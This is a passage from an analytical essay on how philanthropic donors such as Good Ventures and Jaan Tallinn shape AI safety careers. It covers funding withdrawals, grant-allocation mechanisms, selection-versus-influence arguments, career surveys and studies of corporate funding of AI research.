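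Lightcone turned to its readers for donations. At one point its appeal had raised about $1.6 million, slightly more than a year's worth of the Open Philanthropy grants, but Lightcone had to ask again a year later. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) wrote that it needed about $2 million to get through the next year. An organisation that has to raise its budget each year can hardly promise a new employee a job for two.

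The effect on newcomers may have been greater at the summer programmes. Habryka says that SPARC and ESPR, which introduce talented teenagers to rationalist ideas, became ineligible for Good Ventures funding as well, along with rationalist and AI safety community-building in the Czech Republic. Good Ventures has not confirmed this list. If he is right, it withdrew funding from one of the earliest stages of recruitment.

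Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The insect research survived because another funder, The Navigation Fund, was interested in it and agreed to sustain it through 2026. Good Ventures had hoped for roughly this outcome when it said that others might take over. Other projects had no secure replacement funding.

Good Ventures later relaxed some of its limits, and by October 2025 it was open to work on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. Moskovitz has since promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026. The break was less final than it looked in 2024, but employees who had left for other careers might not come back.

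### Whether people keep quiet to protect their grants

The best-known complaint of self-censorship came before the withdrawal. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that narrow, techno-utopian assumptions dominated the study of existential risk. They said senior scholars had tried to stop them publishing because they feared that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost people grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer and Kemp, the same scholars had responded to the paper's argument by saying that the field was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism.

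Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fear was justified. They described nervous colleagues but no threat from a funder, so their account is decent evidence that people were afraid but does little to show that anyone had reason to be. They did not name the scholars, so outsiders can't ask for the other side, and a colleague might also have advised against publishing a paper because it seemed weak. Still, a grantee who believes that her funder punishes critics will be just as cautious if she is wrong.

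Habryka made a similar claim in 2024, saying that other organisations had picked up strong hints from Open Philanthropy that they would lose support if they began work in certain areas. Moskovitz replied that he had not intended a chilling effect and would try to reduce it. He added that many of Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him.

Moskovitz decided to explain less about particular decisions because he found that every explanation gave critics something new to attack. This is understandable, but it probably makes self-censorship worse. A student organiser who knows which topics her funder has ruled out can speak freely about everything else, but one who has to guess is likely to avoid anything that might count.

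The online argument is some evidence that people in the field feel free to criticize funders. Critics told the field's largest donor publicly and at length that his decision was wrong, and he answered them. But Habryka had already lost his grant, and one other participant stayed anonymous. Current grantees know best how free they feel to criticize funders, but they also risk the most by discussing it.

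Another worry is that a dominant funder could make the community's views more uniform. Ahmed and her colleagues found that career advice, forums and prizes in this community reinforce one another, and a dominant funder that pays for several of these could strengthen the effect. Other funders support different views. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches for AI, so a researcher who wants strict limits on AI companies has somewhere to apply. But his fund gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving in 2025. Conservatives have found it harder to get funding, since Coefficient Giving said that some right-of-centre groups doing useful work might not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

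### Limits, matching offers and independent funds

An organisation can protect itself by limiting how much it takes from any one donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget. If the limit is a share c, the most that a group can accept from its main donor is:

outside money × c ÷ (1 − c)

A think tank with $600,000 from other donors can take almost $600,000 from Good Ventures if the limit on Good Ventures' share of its funding is just under 50%. Coefficient Giving points out that this limit works as an implicit matching offer, because each extra dollar from other donors lets the think tank accept about one more from Good Ventures.

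Conversely, if an outside donor who gives $200,000 leaves, the think tank must also give up $200,000 from Good Ventures to stay within its limit. The rule, which was meant to make the group more secure, doubles its loss, and the group may have to lay off twice as many people. A limit also doesn't help when donors take the same advice. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and a group that received money from five of them could look well diversified while depending on one team's opinion.

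Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has a matching programme, which continues this year according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Matching helps if it brings in someone who would not otherwise have given, but if not, it makes the accounts look more balanced without adding an independent supporter.

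Attracting new donors became a larger part of Open Philanthropy's work after the withdrawal. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* calls 2024 a major change of direction because Open Philanthropy had begun to support other funders at scale. Open Philanthropy claims that it can typically offer them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It had reason to be optimistic because it was trying to attract donors, but the claim still implies that Good Ventures is leaving some very good applicants without money.

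Critics of the 2024 decision suggested that Good Ventures could instead give an independent fund a large sum once and let it make its own choices. Moskovitz had proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. San Franciscans blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years. An endowment would protect grantees if a donor changed his mind, but donors have little reason to create one if they would still be blamed for what it funds.

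Habryka says Open Philanthropy also discouraged him from building tools that would have helped other donors give. His evidence is a refused funding request and remarks by Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them. He conceded that it was reasonable to expect Tallinn, the tools' main user, to pay for them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear Habryka's account and wanted more funders as much as Habryka did. He had thought more were arriving until FTX collapsed.

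### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

Tallinn relies on several outside evaluators, called recommenders, to help choose grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at different levels of funding for the applications they evaluate. A student group's first $50,000 might pay for its only organiser, for instance, and its next $50,000 for a nicer retreat. Software uses these estimates to simulate the grants. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, revise their numbers and run the simulation again. The funder decides how much to trust each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

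Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators for Lightcone Commons, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that it uses the same basic method. According to Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, people who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount they agree on. Anyone who wants to give more pays the rest alone.

Suppose a funder trusts Ana with $300,000 and Ben with $100,000. Ana wants to give a fellowship up to $200,000 and spend the rest on a think tank. Ben wants to give the same fellowship up to $100,000 and then support a summer camp that Ana thinks is worthless. They split the first $100,000 of the fellowship three to one, so Ana pays $75,000 and Ben $25,000. Ana pays the second $100,000 herself.

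| Project | From Ana's budget | From Ben's budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | $175,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Think tank | $125,000 | $0 | $125,000 |
| Summer camp | $0 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

If Ana and Ben had voted with their budgets, Ana would have won and the camp would have got nothing. Under this rule, she can't block it. Ben was willing to put his whole budget into the fellowship, but Ana pays for most of it, so he has $75,000 left for the camp, which only he believes in. An applicant therefore needs to persuade just one evaluator.

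Ben's influence still depends on how much the funder trusts him. If the funder gives Ana $380,000 and Ben $20,000, Ben pays $5,000 towards the fellowship and has $15,000 left for the camp. A donor can therefore leave a dissenter with little influence by giving him a small budget, without rejecting any applications.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a process that draws on varied advice but depends on one funder, Tallinn. Twelve recommenders advised him, in a main track and separate tracks for fairness and freedom. They included Irene Solaiman, who has studied the social impact of AI systems, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. That is a wider range of opinion than most grantmakers consult. The fund expected Tallinn's 2026 rounds to distribute $20 million to $40 million. If he stopped giving, its grantees would lose that money,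 even if the recommenders still supported their work.

Lightcone Commons tries to reduce this dependence by bringing in more funders. Its tentative list for the first round totals about $24 million. Tallinn would give $10 million if the others together give at least as much, Moskovitz would give about $5 million, and the rest would come from two anonymous donors, two funds and two smaller donors. The Herfindahl index of funder concentration for that list is about 0.25, less than half the field's figure for 2025. Habryka estimates that a donor who relies on the evaluators would spend about ten hours per round, which would suit someone with as little time as Moskovitz.

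The platform has its own weak points. It pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so they earn more if their opinions appeal to the largest funders. Habryka selects the evaluators, except those a funder brings along. The platform also charges a 3% fee, which it lowers for large funders. At the full rate, four rounds a year of $20 million each would bring in $2.4 million before costs, more than Lightcone needed from its readers for 2026. Based on the tentative list, about 60% of the money subject to that fee would come from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

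## Whether the money steers people or follows them

Donors clearly affect which AI safety jobs exist. Their critics make a stronger claim, that rich people draw talent away from where it would otherwise go, for their own benefit and at other people's expense. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Donors have interests that differ from the mission they say they are paying for.
2. Their money decides which routes into the field exist and who gets onto them.
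3. As a result, people end up in jobs they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The difference serves the donor.
5. The difference harms the field or the public.

A critic's argument holds only if all five claims are true. If only the last is false, donors do steer people, but toward work that does good, which is what grantmakers hope for.

### Intent and incentives

In one version of the argument, donors deliberately set up programmes to get staff, allies or defenders. To prove this, a critic needs evidence of what a donor intended. In the other version, nobody plans the outcome. Grantmakers fund work they understand, applicants learn what wins grants, and after ten years most of the people left in the field think rather like the donor.

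*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of medicine. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal memos public, which showed what those companies intended. No lawsuit had done the same for technology companies' academic grants, so the paper argues only that the incentives would distort research, whatever the companies intended.

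The overlapping grants that critics of the AI safety network list are weak evidence of a plan. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022), in *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, used American tax records to trace nearly a million grants to universities and research institutions. Two funders who shared one recipient were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random. About 69% of grants recurred the following year, and donors gave seven times as many grants in their home state as expected by chance. So when a few Californian donors repeatedly fund the same Californian organisations, they are behaving much like other donors to science. This doesn't answer the second version of the argument, because a field can drift toward its funders' opinions without any plan.

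### Objections to the five premises

A defender can reject the first premise by pointing to Tallinn, who signed a call for a ban on superintelligence even though such a ban could destroy much of his own fortune. Reducing the risk from AI seems to be his main interest as well as his stated mission. But he and every other donor have opinions about how to reduce it, and large parts of the field disagree with those opinions. A newcomer can therefore have reason to worry about a donor who is sincere.

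One objection to the second premise is that mentors, senators' offices and newsrooms usually choose the individuals, and a determined student can get a doctorate on public money or apply straight to an AI company. But a place has to exist before a mentor can fill it. A grantmaker that supplies more than half of a field's philanthropic money has a lot of influence over how many places there are and what kinds of work they are for.

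Defenders reply to the third premise that the recruits would have come anyway. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, quotes another grantmaker whose own career began with a grant and a fellowship. This person would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but thinks the programmes got them there much faster.

The post itself argues that fairly simple recruitment programmes reliably change careers. Its author's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to increase the number of people working on AI risk. If nearly all the recruits would have come anyway, most of that money was wasted, so a funder who says it was well spent must accept that the third premise is true of many people.

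The fourth premise looks doubtful in several of the cases where the outcome is known. Half of Bankman-Fried's staff at Alameda quit, Thiel came to see Yudkowsky as a menace, and one more researcher at Anthropic adds very little to a shareholder's wealth. But donors can gain in other ways. Abdalla and Abdalla used the history of tobacco to identify four things a company can get by funding academics: a responsible image, influence over universities' decisions, influence over research questions, and a chance to spot sympathetic people. A donor can spot sympathetic people even if most of his grantees disagree with him.

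Open Philanthropy openly wanted something similar, describing its capacity-building work as finding and supporting people who could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". To its credit, the funder included critics, but critics who also hope for a grant have a reason to soften their criticism.

People in the field disagree about the fifth premise. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader defended MATS with made-up numbers. If 10,000 researchers are making AI more capable and 1,000 are making it safer, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. On this view, the programme helps even if half its alumni work on capabilities. The actual record is about eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities.

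The example assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends mainly on how soon very powerful systems arrive, 500 extra capabilities researchers bring that date closer and leave safety researchers less time to finish. Another reader objected that safety work can itself speed up AI development if it makes today's models reliable enough to sell but doesn't carry over to much more capable ones.

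A third reader thought that recruiting people to worry about AI had loosely led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably make the recruiting strongly harmful overall. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits as broadly, including a long public record of unselfish concern about the danger. He still found it plausible that the overall effect was negative. He expects programmes to do harm if they place recruits where incentives favour building more powerful AI, and good if they place them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

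Steering can also hurt the recruits. The discussion around *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* gives two hypothetical examples. Alice gives part of her income to effective charities until 80,000 Hours convinces her that her career matters far more. She can't get any of the jobs it recommends, and ends up neither donating nor doing the work. Any real people like her would be missing from lists of alumni. Bob already has a job in a cause that many effective altruists consider a top priority, but he defers to the apparent consensus and moves to AI, where he is less suited to the work.

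### Two explanations for the same 80%

Suppose a funder believes that safety researchers should work inside AI companies, and a year after its fellowship, 80 of the 100 fellows agree. The funder may have picked people who already thought so (selection), or the fellowship may have changed their minds (influence).

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places on a fellowship, and 400 of them already agree with its funder. If the programme only selects for agreement, it admits 80 people who agree and 20 who don't, and nobody changes their mind. If it only influences its fellows, it ignores opinions when admitting them, so 40 agree at the start, and another 40 come to agree during the year. In both cases, 80 fellows agree with the funder by the end of the year.

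Comparing the fellows with all 900 rejected applicants does little to distinguish selection from influence. The fellows agree with the funder more often than the rejected applicants in both cases. Under selection, 320 of the rejected applicants (36%) agree with the funder, compared with 360 (40%) under influence, and a small survey could easily miss a difference of four points.

A lottery would separate the two explanations. The programme would choose 200 finalists by its usual standards and admit 100 of them at random. The other 100 would then be the same sort of people as the fellows, but without the fellowship.

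| Who agrees with the funder | Selection only | Influence only |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows, when they applied | 80% | 40% |
| Fellows, a year later | 80% | 80% |
| All rejected applicants, a year later | 36% | 40% |
| Finalists who lost the lottery, a year later | 80% | 40% |

A real result would probably fall in between. If 65% of the losing finalists agreed a year later, the fellowship would account for 15 of the 80 points. The programme could also compare how many people in each group went to work for an AI company.

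MATS could get fairly close to this without a lottery by asking its fellows, and the people who narrowly missed a place, to rank the risks from AI again a year later. The link between applicants' rankings and mentors' choices suggests some selection, but it doesn't show whether the fellowship changes anyone's ranking.

Even a lottery among applicants could underestimate a donor's influence. Some of the losers would get into another fellowship that the same donor funds. Other applicants would count as people who already agreed, even though the years they spent in a student club funded by the donor may have persuaded them.

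Surveys of effective altruists are ambiguous in the same way. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, people who were more involved in the movement more strongly supported longtermist causes, which aim to protect the far future and include reducing the risk from AI. The movement may have persuaded them, or people who cared more about malaria may have become less involved.

According to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, 57.2% of respondents thought it at least probable that they would have joined even if the movement had done little about the causes they cared about most at the time. Many of them apparently came for the general ideas, so someone could still influence which cause they work on after joining. However, people are not very good at guessing what they would have done in different circumstances.

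### What people in the field told their funder

The most direct evidence comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. For the first, in late 2020, it invited 242 people whom it or its advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, mostly in AI, preventing pandemics, or building the movement itself, and 217 replied. The survey took about three hours, and each respondent could receive $200 or have it sent to a charity.

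The survey asked people to think of siblings or classmates with similar abilities and backgrounds, and to list the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do compared with those peers. Of the 867 answers, about 38% named a particular person, or an organisation, a piece of writing or a discussion group connected with effective altruism. With vaguer answers such as "the EA community" included, 45% to 50% clearly had to do with the movement. The others were things like a supportive family or an open mind.

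Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the most helpful influences included 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. Groups at four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, accounted for 40% to 55% of the benefit that respondents credited to all local and university groups. Respondents first heard of these ideas at age 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been better.

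The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies. Sixty per cent of respondents said that at least one of their top four influences was something Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only 4% named Open Philanthropy itself. If the money steered these people, most of them experienced it indirectly, through a friend's invitation or career advice.

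These results give the third premise real support, because respondents knew their own lives and could name other influences, such as their parents. But Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people they rated highly, and some of the advisers worked for organisations that the 2020 survey asked about. If Open Philanthropy tended to know and admire people who had come through programmes it funded, those programmes were bound to look influential.

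In 2020 Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by its estimate of how much good that person's career would do. OpenAI scored far better with the weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their impact. A critic who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would give those employees a low or negative weight. The weighted results therefore depend on a judgment about the fifth premise.

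Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey captured very little about people who had started toward such work and left, or people the community had put off, so a club that attracted ten students and repelled thirty would look like a pure success. Open Philanthropy could see who gave each answer, and partly for that reason it advised readers to mostly ignore its own score. It also kept most of the ranking private, partly to avoid harming organisations that had scored badly.

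Another problem with the 60% figure is that it counts people who credited an organisation the team was funding by 2023, even though some of these organisations would have existed with less money or with money from another funder. University clubs, for example, cost little to run, so a club that changed a respondent's life might have met without a grant.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* adds career stories, most of them summaries written by Claude. These suggest that selection and influence can both shape one person's career. Max Nadeau already believed at school that human-level AI was coming and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know that anyone worked on this. At a retreat in 2022 he met someone who offered him a job teaching on a Redwood Research course. He stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. The teaching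 led to an internship, and he now works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving. He might never have had that job without the people he met.

Another person in the post became convinced at a 2022 workshop that AI safety was a big deal. The author picked people who seemed to be doing valuable work, so the stories can't show how common either pattern is.

### How the community won over its donors

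In the best-known cases, the ideas came before the donors, which counts against the view that donors invented the cause to recruit people. Yudkowsky's institute was five years old when Thiel began matching gifts to it in December 2005. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute had been writing publicly and in depth about how to give an AI the right values since at least 2001, when very few others were paying attention to the problem.

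Tallinn had already made his money from Skype when he read Yudkowsky and then met him. He recalls being struck by the idea that the human brain would soon stop being the main thing shaping the future. In 2012 he put about $200,000 into co-founding a centre at Cambridge to study threats to humanity's survival. Bankman-Fried did not yet have a fortune when MacAskill persuaded him to earn one.

Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI through their advisers on giving. They had formed a partnership with GiveWell, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. Open Philanthropy says that its staff's informal conversations with MIRI over several years contributed to its decision to investigate the risks from advanced AI, which later became one of its focus areas. The couple's money therefore followed after MIRI had helped to convince the staff.

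But the donors and their staff still had a great deal of power after the community had persuaded them. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and eight outside academics to help judge MIRI's recent work. It concluded that the results it reviewed were roughly what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and it gave MIRI a single grant of $500,000 instead.

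The four to six researchers whom MIRI might have hired had to find other work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly because it expected the institute to bring new people into the field without generally drawing them away from places where they would probably do more good, "such as top AI labs". It favored the labs because it and its advisers had an intuition that safety research works best alongside the most advanced AI development. Open Philanthropy had accepted the community's cause but rejected a large part of its founder's plan.

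The decision may well have been right. The advisers agreed that MIRI's approach was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years, and deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI since. Open Philanthropy also admitted its judgement was uncertain, and later gave MIRI much more. Still, the episode is good evidence for the second premise. Campos and Schiff write more generally that such funding allowed Open Philanthropy "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

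### Studies of company money in AI research

Researchers have measured corporate funding of AI research more closely than philanthropic funding. The most quoted figure comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who looked up tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

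The study established the funding of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015, and 19 of them (58%) had received company money. It could not establish the funding of another 16, so the share among all 49 is between 39%, if none of the 16 had received company money, and 71%, if all of them had. When the study also counted graduate funding and past employment, including internships, 32 of the 33 had some tie to a company.

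The same study found that 48 of 83 AI professors in general had received company money, which is also 58%. The companies seem to have funded AI researchers of all kinds, ethicists among them. This weakens the idea that they set out to buy the ethicists, their likeliest critics. It affects the argument from incentives less, because a professor who relies on a company's grants has a reason to go easy on it, whatever the company intended.

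The study didn't check whether company-funded professors reached different conclusions from other professors. Instead, it relies on research in other fields, such as medicine, where industry funding has often led to biased results. It also covers only four elite universities, as the paper acknowledges.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examines the funding of papers rather than people, using the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no recorded funding.

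As with the fellowship, it is unclear whether the money made the difference. The companies may have paid for computing power that made the papers better, or they may have picked researchers whose work would have been popular anyway. Gnewuch and colleagues also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, but the difference from other papers was only about 2%. Researchers who work on similar problems also tend to cite one another, whoever funds them.

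Neither study has a comparison group like the lottery's losing finalists, so neither can show how much money changed what researchers did. Philanthropists are also hard to compare with technology companies. A technology company generally gains from lenient rules on AI, whereas Tallinn wants strict ones that could cost him billions. A more useful study would compare what researchers wrote about Anthropic before and after they took money from one of its early investors, and do the same for similar researchers who applied and were turned down.

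### Gebru and Torres's claim about a shared ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make a broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people racing to build superhuman AI and the people warning about it belong to the same utopian project, and that this project is already harming marginalised groups and concentrating power.

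If they are right, it hardly matters whether the money steers people or follows them, because donors and recruits would have shared a worldview before they met. The grants would help both carry out a plan they already liked.

The history partly supports this. Campos and Schiff also describe transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism as successive parts of the field's culture. They mention the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute it partly to the rationalists' influence. A newcomer who finds all three movements strange will probably feel out of place in much of the field, whichever donor pays for her course.

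Critics of the term, such as the writer Ozy Brennan, object that it lumps together people with very different beliefs. The donors are an example. Thiel compares Yudkowsky to the Antichrist for wanting to stop AI, while Tallinn has called for a ban on superintelligence. Moskovitz has given more to global health than to anything else, and has stopped funding parts of the rationalist community. The common origins of their ideas don't predict which of these men would fund a campaign to pause AI development and which would fund its opponents.

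Gebru and Torres could reply that the people in these disputes all assume that superhuman AI is coming and matters more than the harms AI already does. That fairly describes many people in the field. But if both speeding up AI and banning it count as signs of the same ideology, almost nothing a donor says about AI could count against the theory.

Donors' spending is a better test. If the ideology excludes concern for present-day harms, its believers should refuse to fund work on them. Some of the donors' funding doesn't fit that prediction. Tallinn's fund has had a separate grant track for fairness, and reporters whose salaries came largely from Coefficient Giving have written about deepfakes and biased models. The same donors spend far more on catastrophic risk, so Gebru and Torres could still be right about the donors' priorities even if a single ideology doesn't explain those priorities.
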